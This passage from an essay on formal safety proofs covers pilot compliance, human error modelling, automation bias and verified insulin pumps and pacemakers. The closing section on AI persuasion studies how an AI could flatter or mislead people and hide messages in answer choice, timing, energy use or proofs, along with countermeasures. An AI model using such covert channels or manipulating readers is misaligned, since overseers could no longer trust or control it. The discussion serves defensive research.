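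Most of the pilots who did not comply still passed the other aircraft safely. Among close encounters with a single instruction to climb, the vertical distance averaged 625 feet when the pilot followed the instruction and 297 feet when the pilot did not respond. The first average comes from only two cases and the second from 17, including one at 24 feet.

Pilots did better in a simulator. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. The theorem needs a pilot who complies throughout, so 96.6 per cent would be the wrong figure to use in a proof. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

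An alternative is to have the aircraft respond automatically. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, an automatic response increased full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers functions that help crews fly the advisories with the autopilot or its guidance display, and others that reduce unnecessary advisories. With an automatic response, a proof no longer has to assume that the pilot reacts within five seconds, only that the pilot leaves the autopilot on. That is probably easier to achieve, but it is still an assumption about a person.

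### Putting mistakes into the model

The ACAS X model treats the pilot as a delay and an acceleration. Many operators do more complicated work, such as programming a pump or following a checklist, which researchers describe with a task model. The task model breaks a goal into smaller activities and then into single actions, with conditions for when the operator may start, repeat or stop each one. A program called a model checker then explores every state that the operator and machine models can reach together.

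In one example, a driver using cruise control meets merging traffic and then a red light. The model checker found a sequence in which the driver follows every rule in the task model and still runs the light. The driver sets the cruise control, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car, and then takes a foot off the accelerator to stop at the light. The car slows only to the cruising speed and holds that speed through the light.

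The driver made no mistakes in that case, so researchers also let the modelled operator skip a step, repeat it or do another action in its place. The number of cases grows quickly: with ten steps and three possible errors at each, there are 30 ways to make one mistake, 405 ways to make two and 3,240 ways to make three. Analysts therefore usually limit the number of mistakes, and the result holds only for operators who stay within that limit. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) discusses such limits and trade-offs for a programmable device.

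Other models try to represent why people make mistakes. One represented a customer at a cash machine whose main goal is to get cash, and the analysis showed that this customer might take the money and leave the card behind. The researchers then changed the machine to return the card before the cash, and proved that customers who behaved as modelled could no longer make this mistake. This is about as good as a proof involving an operator can be, because the design no longer depends on anyone remembering the card.

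An operator may also not hear an alarm, even when the system has been proved to sound it. Bolton's *Using formal methods to engineer safe, secure, and resilient human-interactive systems* describes using a model checker to find out whether one medical alarm can drown out another.

### When the pilot is wrong about the machine

Operators can follow their training perfectly and still do the wrong thing because of mode confusion, which is when they think the machine is in one mode but it is in another.

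*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA simulator study with 22 airline crews. A captain flying a simulated MD-88 airliner set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and armed the function that would stop the climb there. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the function because the levelling-off had begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was left to stop the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm" and levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where there might have been another aircraft in real traffic.

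Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether the function was armed. A third variable represented what a pilot might reasonably believe, that the function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches its height. The model checker searched for a sequence of events that would make this belief false, and found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second.

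Repairing the design took three changes. Other researchers had suggested the first, but when Rushby put it into the model, the checker found a new mismatch, because the pilot could now disarm the function by telling the autopilot to hold its present height. Fixing that exposed another mismatch, which arose if the pilot pressed the arming button a second time during the levelling-off. After the third change, the model had seven reachable states and no mismatches.

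Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. This caused many mismatches, which became harmless when Rushby added a light showing whether the function was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The new proof therefore assumes that the pilot looks at the light.

The method is therefore much better at finding faults than at ruling them out, and Rushby calls it refutation, not verification. A plausible belief is enough to expose a bad design, but to prove that no pilot will be surprised, an analyst would need to include every belief a pilot might hold. Rushby also points out that the method does not cover operators who have too much to attend to or cannot recall how the machine works. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the method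 with simulations of pilots and automation to get some of the advantages of both.

### Estimating how often people fail

A proof that sets a limit on the probability of harm must account for how often operators fail, as well as how. The nuclear industry has studied this for decades as human reliability analysis. One common method is SPAR-H. According to the online guide *SPAR-H*, an analyst starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for working out what is happening and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. Boring and Blackman explain that the analyst then multiplies these rates by eight factors, including stress, complexity and available time.

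Take an operator who has to recognise a dangerous rise in pressure and close a valve. The analyst judges that stress is high, which doubles both rates, and that the diagnosis is moderately complex, which doubles the first again:

diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04

action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The total error probability is 0.042, so the operator should respond correctly about 96 per cent of the time, more than the 90 per cent that the proof for the chemical plant assumed.

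Now suppose a second analyst visits the control room and decides that the display is poor. This multiplies the diagnosis rate by another ten, making the combined multiplier 40. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H uses a correction that keeps the result below one:

diagnosis: (0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.29

The operator now responds correctly only about 71 per cent of the time, so the plant does not meet the proof's assumption. The analysts disagree about one word on a form.

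The method also accounts for dependence between people's errors, which the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes as one of five steps in an estimate. Suppose a supervisor with the same error rate of 0.042 checks the operator's decision. If their errors were independent, both would fail about 18 times in 10,000. But they sit in the same room and look at the same display, so an analyst might rate their dependence as high. SPAR-H then gives the supervisor a (1 + 0.042)/2, or 52 per cent, chance of failing once the operator has. Both would fail about 219 times in 10,000, so the supervisor's check only roughly halves the risk.

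### Predictions against crews

The International HRA Empirical Study tested methods of this kind against real operators. Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and about a dozen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. In one emergency, crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. One of the 14 crews failed to do so in time when the signs were clear, and seven failed in a harder version. In another task, a valve was leaking although its indicator showed it as closed, and all seven crews that faced it failed to take the required action within five minutes.

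The analysts could often tell which tasks would be hard, but several greatly underestimated the error rate for the leaking valve. Their estimates for a single task often differed by a factor of ten or more. The teams had used different methods, so it was unclear how much of the spread came from the analysts themselves. In the later US HRA Empirical Study, at least two teams applied each method to crews in an American plant's simulator. Teams using the same method still sometimes differed by about as much, partly because they had understood the task differently before assigning numbers.

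Both studies also had too few crews to establish much about rare errors. Even if all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Newer methods describe the task in more detail. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and calculates an error rate from the ways each can fail. The regulator then paid PNNL, a US national laboratory, to examine the technical basis for the multipliers that turn working conditions into error rates. This suggests that the multipliers are still open to question.

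The wide spread between analysts may be less of a problem for a proof than it sounds, because a behaviour set can include the whole range. If that range ran from 71 to 96 per cent, the chemical plant would need a better interlock.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

These methods mostly concern operators who actively run a plant. An AI system may instead leave people to watch it and step in when it goes wrong, and experiments since the 1990s have shown that people find this difficult.

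Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about a third when its reliability was constant. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students only gauges, and gave others the same gauges plus a computer aid that pointed out important events. The students with only gauges noticed 97 per cent of the events, while those with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed.

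People who check the output of recent AI systems have similar trouble. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. One group got correct advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

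In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made disagreeing more work than agreeing, and they accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI mattered even more, and people who were sceptical of it caught more of its errors.

That last result bears on whether the words "proved safe" would make an operator less careful, though none of these experiments tested this. A simple direct test would be to give two groups the same system with the same faults, tell only one group that it comes with a mathematical proof of safety, and count the faults each group catches. The existing evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the proof would make people less vigilant, because it would give them a reason to trust the system and, if the proof were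 good, they would also see very few failures.

Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

Better automation can still make a system safer, even if its operator then misses a larger share of the errors. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 100 uses and its operator misses 20 per cent of the errors, so that 20 in 10,000 uses cause harm. Engineers then verify most of the software and reduce the errors to one in 1,000, but the operator, who now rarely sees one, misses 60 per cent, so that six in 10,000 uses cause harm. The verified system is more than three times as safe, but an engineer who assumed that the operator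 still missed only 20 per cent would have claimed that it was ten times as safe.

People can also lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Even so, a proof that relies on a person as the backup should be based on the skill that person will have after years of using the machine, rather than their skill when it was installed.

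### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

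These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Aircraft equipment has its own safety law, and Article 14 does not apply to it directly.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to step in. A provider could meet that requirement without measuring how often overseers do step in, but a proof depends on that rate. The pilots in the radar study had a clear warning, a simple instruction and full authority to act, which is most of what the article requires, yet about four in ten did not respond as the ACAS X proof assumes.

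The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with the supervisor in the control room, the second check adds less if both people see the same two photographs and the same high confidence score.

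## Can a living body be bounded well enough for a proof about its treatment?

Designers can train an operator, or replace one with an autopilot, but they have to take a patient's body as it is. A pacemaker can limit the timing of its own pulses whatever the heart does, but an insulin pump can't keep glucose within limits whatever the body does, because the same dose may be too small on one day and dangerous on another. Any useful proof about the pump therefore has to assume something about the body.

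### A body in three equations

Physiologists have modelled glucose and insulin with anything from two to 19 variables, according to a list in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017). One of the simplest models, which Richard Bergman and colleagues developed around 1980, has three. With terms for a meal and a pump, it looks like this:

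dG/dt = p₁(G₀ − G) − XG + m(t)

dX/dt = p₃I − p₂X

dI/dt = u(t)/V − nI

- G is blood glucose, and dG/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- G₀ is the level glucose would drift back to without insulin from the pump.
- I is the pump's insulin in the blood, and X is its delayed effect on glucose.
- m(t) is the glucose arriving from a meal, and u(t) is the rate at which the pump infuses insulin.
- V is the volume the insulin spreads through, and n is how fast the body clears it.
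- p₁, p₂ and p₃ are numbers that differ from person to person.

The equation for X accounts for the delay. Insulin's effect builds up while there is insulin in the blood and fades slowly afterwards, even if the pump has stopped. The ratio p₃/p₂ is the person's insulin sensitivity, which determines how strongly a given amount of insulin eventually acts.

Suppose p₁ is 0.01 per minute and G₀ is 250 mg/dL (invented figures). With a steady infusion and no food, glucose settles at p₁G₀/(p₁ + X). If X is also 0.01 per minute, glucose settles at 125 mg/dL, in the middle of the safe range. If the person becomes twice as sensitive to insulin while the pump keeps the same infusion rate, X doubles and glucose settles at 83. At three times the original sensitivity, it settles at about 63, below the safe minimum of 70.

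Sensitivity also changes within one person. *Staying Alive* (2025), a study of how learned models go out of date, simulated a patient with type 2 diabetes whose sensitivity fell by 40 per cent over a year. In the example above, the same fall would raise glucose from 125 to 156. Sensitivity varies over a day too, so the simulator in *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling* (2025) includes a daily cycle.

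Meals enter through m(t), which nothing else in the equations determines. Engineers call such an input a disturbance, because it affects the system from outside. Exercise is harder to handle because it changes the equations' parameters as well as their inputs. Working muscles take up glucose without needing insulin, and exercise also makes the body more sensitive to the insulin it has. Alcohol and prescription drugs can also change both. A proof has to state the range of disturbances it covers, since a large enough meal would push glucose past any upper limit.

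### One virtual patient, overnight

Chen and colleagues proved limits on glucose levels for a simple controller paired with a more detailed, ten-variable model of the body by Chiara Dalla Man and colleagues. The controller chooses among five insulin rates based on the sensor reading. It stops the insulin when the reading falls to 75 and moves to higher rates at 120, 180 and 300. They designed the controller as a test problem for verification tools, not for use in patients.

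The proof covers a 12-hour night. The patient eats a meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start, when glucose is between 120 and 160 mg/dL, and then eats nothing else. The sensor gives a reading every five minutes, which may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, and the errors can follow any pattern. A program called Flow* calculated a set of values guaranteed to contain every path glucose could take in the model under these conditions. Each run took less than five minutes.

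| Requirement | Lower insulin rates | Higher insulin rates |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | Proved | Proved |
| Never above 300 | Not proved | Proved |
| Between 70 and 180 for the last two hours | Not met | Not met |

At the lower rates, the calculated set included values above 300, but no simulation went that high. The set is an over-approximation, so the calculation can't establish whether the danger is real.

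The theorem allows for a range of meals, starting levels and sensor errors, but only for one body, because the researchers used a single published set of parameters. Earlier work by another group on a controller for use during surgery covered ranges of patient parameters but, as Chen and colleagues point out, left out meals and sensor noise. A hospital treating different people who eat different meals would need a proof that covers both kinds of range, and the calculated set would be wider.

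Some of the assumptions are also easy to break. The FDA's standard for these sensors allows larger errors in some low readings than the proof does, so a sensor could meet the standard and still fall outside the proof. The model omits exercise and the hormones that counteract low glucose. Chen and colleagues also replaced the model's meal equations with a simpler curve, without proving that the curve stays within a known distance of the original. They argued that the original equations only approximated error-prone laboratory measurements. That is reasonable as engineering, but it makes the link between the theorem and the published model partly a matter of judgement.

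A more realistic range can come from the patient's own records. Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, inferred nondeterministic models from such records and used them to tune a controller. This combines behaviour sets with statistical learning, but the set covers only what the patient's body did during the recording period.

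### Looking for failures in a tested controller

Chen and colleagues' controller was simple enough to verify, but real controllers usually aren't, and researchers may learn more by looking for cases where they fail. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System* (2017), Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues connected the unmodified software of a controller then in phase II clinical trials to the Dalla Man model. The software, about 900 lines of code, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It stops the pump if the prediction is 80 or lower and may add insulin if the prediction is 150 or higher.

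The researchers listed ten things the system should not do, and a program searched for inputs that would make it do them. The program could vary the size and timing of two meals, the user's own doses and 120 separate sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL each. For each simulated night, it calculated how close the system had come to breaking a requirement. For example, if glucose had to stay above 70 mg/dL and its lowest point was 95, the margin was 25.

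The search found violations of eight of the ten requirements. In some runs the pump resumed insulin while glucose was already below 70, and in one it switched off for five minutes while glucose was around 400. In others the controller caused low glucose on a night when the same patient's glucose would have stayed above 80 with the same meals and doses but no controller. No clinical trial could make this comparison, because it can't observe a patient on the same night both with and without the controller.

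Sensor errors were the main cause. A few misleading readings could make the software predict a rise when glucose was falling. The researchers say they let the errors take almost any pattern and don't know how likely these patterns are in real sensors. An earlier version of the system had given promising results in a home trial with 45 patients. Both findings can be true, since a controller may help on most nights and still do harm on rare combinations of inputs.

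The program found no violation of two of the requirements, but that does not prove they always hold. One was that the controller never adds insulin when glucose is at or below 80. In 750 simulated nights, the closest the program came to a violation was a brief extra dose at about 90, but 750 nights is a very small sample when more than 120 inputs can vary.

### A model that learned insulin raises glucose

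Equations are difficult to fit to a particular patient because they contain many parameters and some quantities that doctors can't easily measure. Many researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict glucose directly from sensor and pump records. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether three such networks obeyed the physiological rule that more insulin should not raise glucose if everything else stays the same.

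All three networks predicted glucose an hour ahead from the last half-hour of records. They were about equally accurate, with 61 to 63 per cent of predictions within 20 per cent of the true value. To check the rule, the researchers made two copies of each network and gave them identical inputs, except that one copy's input included up to 0.1 units more insulin at a single moment. They then calculated the largest possible difference between the two predictions.

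Two of the networks broke the rule badly. In one case, which used a real patient's glucose readings, the latest reading was 43, which is dangerously low. The network predicted a reading of 181 an hour later. When the researchers added 0.1 units of insulin to an earlier dose, the prediction rose to 208. A controller that used this network's predictions might have responded to low glucose by giving more insulin.

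The networks had probably learned this from people's habits. People take a large dose of insulin just before they eat, and the meal then raises their glucose. The networks' data included the doses and the rises that often followed, but not the meals. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because it would have contained the same pattern without the meals that explained it.

For the third network, the researchers restricted the signs of its internal weights so that extra insulin could never raise its glucose prediction, and their check confirmed this. This was a proof about the network, and a fairly weak one, since a network whose predictions didn't depend on insulin at all would also pass. A dosing algorithm requires information about how far glucose will fall, and only measurements on patients can provide that.

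### Verified limits around an untrusted algorithm

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) lets a neural network choose insulin doses but limits how far it can depart from a simple controller that reacts only to what the sensor and pump have already recorded. The limit works without relying on the predictive model being right. This design resembles the monitors and backup controllers described earlier.

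The researchers reason that people need a steady background supply of insulin even when they don't eat, because the liver keeps releasing glucose. The neural network is therefore allowed to deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin in advance. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour (an invented figure), that is at most 2.4 units. If the network predicted a meal that never comes, the pump can withhold insulin while the liver's glucose uses up the surplus. The researchers accept that glucose might still fall too low in the worst case.

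They tested the limit on 21 virtual patients with a malicious algorithm that gave ten times the right dose. Without the limit, the patients had low glucose all the time. With it, their glucose was in the safe range 78 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent under the non-malicious algorithm.

The proofs concern the dosing code. The team rewrote it in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and found nine bugs. All were outside the core algorithms, in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings, but that affected the core in unexpected ways. The verified function that calculates doses has 25 lines, whereas the equivalent in OpenAPS, a widely used open-source system, has 1,192. The phone runs a version in another language, Swift, which the team translated by hand from the verified one and tested, so a translation error could still make the two differ.

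GlucOS also checks the body. Every five minutes, it compares the change in glucose with what its equations predict. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the system stops the insulin. After two hours of this, it alerts the user and hands over control. The researchers call the expected agreement a "biological invariant". They report a proof that it holds if the sensor's errors stay within the manufacturer's limits, but the proof can only cover the software and its model, because real bodies don't always match the equations.

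In one man, the invariant failed 9 per cent of the time over 90 days, or about two hours a day. A guarantee that applied only while the invariant held would have lapsed every day. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the system never had to hand over control. When the researchers reviewed the most recent week with him, they found that exercise had caused all five of the longer episodes.

He was the only person who used GlucOS to dose insulin. In the one reported week of neural-network control, he spent 97.2 per cent of the time in the safe range, compared with 96.3 per cent under the simple controller. Six students used only the GlucOS alerts, and their time with low glucose fell from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent over two months, but there was no control group. These results are encouraging, but they provide very little evidence of how the limits would work for children, or for anyone whose glucose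 is harder to control.

### Hearts that could not exist

A pacemaker is a much better subject for proof. It has a wire in one of the heart's upper chambers (the atria) and another in one of the lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump blood out of the heart. The pacemaker detects when each chamber is active and sends a pulse if a natural beat doesn't come in time. The only information it receives about the heart is the timing of signals at these two points, so a model can allow for every possible sequence of signals and still be small enough to check.

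Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2013) built five models of the heart in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*. The most detailed was a network of pieces of tissue, each with its own recovery time. The simplest was two points that could become active at any moment. Each simpler model was a sound over-approximation of the more detailed ones, so a pacemaker that is safe with the simplest heart is safe with all five.

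The proofs used the simplest heart model and a pacemaker model based on descriptions from the manufacturer, Boston Scientific. They established two limits for all 8,000 combinations of the pacemaker's settings. The gap between ventricular beats is never longer than the doctor's setting allows, and the pacemaker never paces the ventricles sooner after the last beat than its maximum rate permits.

This comes close to a guarantee for every patient, because the model contains almost no assumptions about the heart. But in the proof, a pulse from the pacemaker counts as a beat. If the wire has come loose or the muscle no longer responds, the heart misses beats even though the theorem is still true.

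The simplest model is less useful for questions about how the heart and pacemaker affect each other. In some patients the atria occasionally beat very fast. Signals reach the ventricles through a small piece of tissue called the AV node, which needs time to recover after each signal and so blocks many of the fast ones. A pacemaker can bypass this protection by pacing the ventricles each time it detects an atrial beat. When Jiang and colleagues used the model checker to test whether the ventricles could race in this way, it produced a case in which the node let every signal through, although no real node recovers quickly enough to do that.

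Jiang and colleagues then used a more detailed model that included a recovery time for the node. The impossible heart disappeared, and the checker found the real problem, which was that the pacemaker drove the ventricles too fast. Including impossible hearts in a model doesn't weaken a proof of safety, but it can make a safe device look dangerous, so someone who understands hearts has to decide which cases to discard. Discarding too many is the greater risk, because if a modeller rules out a heart that a few patients have, the next proof won't cover those patients.

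*Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (2016) replaced much of this manual work with a tree of heart models. Experts still judge whether the most detailed counterexample describes a heart that could exist.

Pacemakers have a mode for fast atrial rhythms in which they stop matching the ventricles to the atria. Jiang and colleagues checked a model of this feature and found two faults. When the pacemaker switched back to normal, its next pulse could come late. In an invented example with a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute and a normal delay of 150 milliseconds between the chambers, the gap could reach 1,150 milliseconds, or 52 beats a minute. The pacemaker also ignores atrial signals for a short time after each ventricular beat, so it could miss every other beat of a fast atrial rhythm and never switch modes. The researchers had no access to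 the manufacturer's software and did not establish whether the real device had these faults.

### What supports the virtual patients

Every result about insulin depends on the accuracy of the glucose model, unlike the pacemaker's two limits, which hardly depend on the heart model. The best-known source of evidence for such models is the UVA/Padova simulator, which the universities of Virginia and Padua built around the Dalla Man model. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues described it in 2009 as a population of 300 virtual patients, with 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

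This decision was important but limited. Developers normally test a new controller on animals to decide whether it is safe enough to try on a few closely supervised people. A simulator can serve that purpose without modelling every response a human body might have. Chen and colleagues note that simulated trials mostly use fixed meals and report averages, such as time in the safe range, and are not mainly intended to test whether a system is correct.

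Since 2008, new versions of the simulator have added the hormone glucagon, which raises glucose, and changes in insulin sensitivity during the day. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) notes that other researchers have extended models of this kind to physical activity. Each addition makes the model more realistic, but it is also something that proofs about the earlier version left out.

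Virtual patients can make evidence look more independent than it is. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes training a neural network on 40 simulated days from each of 30 virtual patients, then formally checking its predictions. If the simulator is wrong about some group of real patients, the network will probably learn the same mistake, and further tests on the simulator won't expose it.

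Standards for judging such models start from their intended use. Under V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, a manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer, then considers how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The same glucose model might need only modest support if doctors use it to choose which controller to try first in hospital, but far more if it were the only evidence that a pump could run unattended overnight.

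The FDA took a similar approach in its November 2023 guidance on computer models in applications for medical devices. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would apply to the Dalla Man equations but not to the neural networks that Kushner and colleagues tested. In January 2025 the agency proposed a seven-step process for AI models that support decisions about drugs, again based on the model's purpose and risk. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue.

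None of these documents sets a general limit on how wrong a model may be. Engineers who follow them can show that a model is credible for a purpose, usually by comparing its predictions with measurements. A proof requires a bound on how far the body can depart from the model in the worst case, which is harder to learn from measurements taken mostly on ordinary days.

### What trials and recalls revealed

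The strongest evidence that automated insulin delivery works comes from trials on patients. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to an automated system or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. After six months, time in the safe range had risen from 61 to 71 per cent in the automated group and stayed at 59 per cent in the other. The difference between the groups was about 2.6 hours a day.

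In a 97-participant trial of an open-source system (Burnside et al., 2022), time in range also rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the automated group and fell slightly in the control group. The system used an OpenAPS algorithm that nobody had formally verified, so a controller can evidently help people a great deal without a proof.

Trials are much weaker evidence about rare harm. Nobody in Brown and colleagues' trial had severe low glucose, but the 112 people in the automated group contributed only about 56 years of use. With no events in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 19 years of use, at 95 per cent confidence. One participant developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after the tube that carries insulin into the body failed.

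Larger problems emerged when many more people used the devices. The figures below come from the FDA's recall notices and, for the sensors, from Abbott's announcement. They are reports of harm associated with a fault, and do not always establish that the fault caused the harm.

| Device | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic pumps (2020) | A loose or broken ring failed to hold the insulin cartridge in place | 2,175 injuries and one death |
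| Omnipod 5 phone app (2023) | The app could drop a decimal point typed at the start of a dose | Risk of a large overdose |
| Tandem phone app (2024) | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery | 224 injuries |
| Abbott glucose sensors (2025) | Some sensors gave falsely low readings | 736 serious events and seven deaths |

A user of the Omnipod app who typed ".5" might have received five units instead of half a unit. Formal verification is well suited to finding this kind of bug, and it found similar ones in GlucOS's user settings. It could have found Tandem's fault only if the same model had included both the phone app and the pump's battery. A proof about software can't rule out a broken ring or a faulty batch of sensors.

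The body can also make the loop unsafe in ways that this list does not include. Regulators recall faulty products, but a patient whose glucose drops unexpectedly after a long run has no faulty product to report. Such events may appear only as low readings in the patient's records, as they did in the GlucOS study.

Daily use of GlucOS also revealed smaller problems that no simulation had suggested. One student went canoeing and stopped receiving alerts, because the alert software relied on the internet. The team moved the alert software into the core program on the phone, which enlarged the trusted part of the system. The control loop failed to complete about 3.5 per cent of its runs, most often because the phone could not communicate with the pump.

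### Cells in a factory

Manufacturers also have to control living things when they grow cells to make drugs. ARIA's programme has funded work on this through SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH. ARIA reports that the team has identified and validated the most promising applications and is working with industrial partners to build and test them.

In May 2026 HASH wrote that its work covered manufacturing as well as supply chains, but gave no factory results and no proof about a particular process. One of its tools uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from stage to stage as steps finish. A proof about a Petri net could show that no batch leaves the factory before it has passed a purity test, but not that the cells will grow properly or that the test will detect every contaminant.

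That may be enough for many purposes, because a factory can wait for the test result and throw away a bad batch. Losing a batch is expensive, and patients may have to wait for their medicine, but the manufacturer doesn't need to predict exactly what the cells will do.

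## Does the guarantee hold for people whom the AI can persuade?

An AI's report on a batch of cells might influence the manager who reads it, though it can't influence the cells. Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in a post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which recommends the approach for AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to because they might be able to model and exploit human psychology. One commenter, who had spent part of a PhD on programs that write other programs, strongly expected the approach to fail in this case, and asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it.

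### An AI can search for what the model left out

An AI that writes messages can choose the ones for which the proof's model of the reader is wrong. A driver who brakes harder than a proof assumes, or an operator who misses an alarm, also departs from the model, but neither is trying to find a gap in the proof.

Suppose an AI can send an employee any of 10,000 messages, and the model correctly predicts a harmless response to all but one. The model would be wrong once in 10,000 times if the AI picked messages at random, but it will be wrong every time if the AI is looking for the harmful response. The earlier discount for errors in the model, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is still valid, but ε now has to limit the error for the worst message the AI could find. Tests on typical messages provide little evidence about that error.

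An AI can mislead people without being malicious. If its training rewards answers that users approve of, it will tend towards messages that win approval, including misleading ones. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, see an early sign of this in chatbots that flatter their users.

Averaging over many people also helps less here than it did with the kettles, because people who talk to the same AI share an influence, while households switch on their kettles for mostly separate reasons. If the AI pushes everyone in one direction, the effect on their responses will not average out.

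### Letting the AI choose only one bit

The simplest way to prevent an AI from persuading people is to keep it from addressing them. It could send settings to a power grid or code to a compiler, and people would see only the results. This works as long as nobody has to read the output. But an engineer who builds a bridge from an AI's design will study the design, and the AI could hide a message in details that don't affect safety, such as the exact spacing of the bolts.

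Ammann's defence against hidden messages is to require one proof that the solution is correct and another that no other solution is correct. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

A proper sudoku puzzle, for example, has only one solution, so an AI that fills it in cannot choose the digits. If someone removes a few of the printed digits, the puzzle might have 255 solutions. Counting the option to decline, the AI then has 256 choices, or eight bits, which is enough to encode one letter in standard computer codes. Over 100 such puzzles, it could spell out a 100-letter message while giving only correct solutions. In general, an AI with k acceptable answers can convey up to log₂(k + 1) bits each time.

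A designer can often restore uniqueness by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the solution that forms the smallest number when its grid is read as a single row of 81 digits. This makes the proof harder, because the AI must also show that no smaller solution exists.

The limit covers only the choice of answer, and another commenter on the post listed other ways an AI could get a message out. It could answer some questions faster than others, or use more energy on them. It could place a message in its internal workings, where researchers who inspect them could read it. It could also send a message through its choice of proof, since a theorem can have many proofs, so the checker should pass on the answer and delete the proof. Engineers could prevent messages sent through timing by releasing every answer after the same delay.

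The bits also add up across answers, so a thousand answers could carry a thousand bits, or about 125 letters. The same commenter therefore suggested assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits, and allowing the AI at most N uses. This assumption is a real candidate for an over-approximation of psychology because it needs no theory of how minds work, but nobody knows a safe value of N. The commenter thought several values of N would be needed, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than the same number over a year.

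The length of a message is a poor measure of its danger. The false alarm from Thule carried little more than one bit of information (whether missiles were coming), yet it could have started a war if people had agreed in advance to act on it. An AI limited to one bit could also decline to answer when its users most needed help.

A unique answer can still be harmful. For example, "Which of these 100 messages would get the most people to reveal a password?" may have a single correct answer. The AI would have no choice about what to answer, but a criminal could still use it. People need some other protection from whoever asks the question, because uniqueness only protects them from the AI's influence over the answer.

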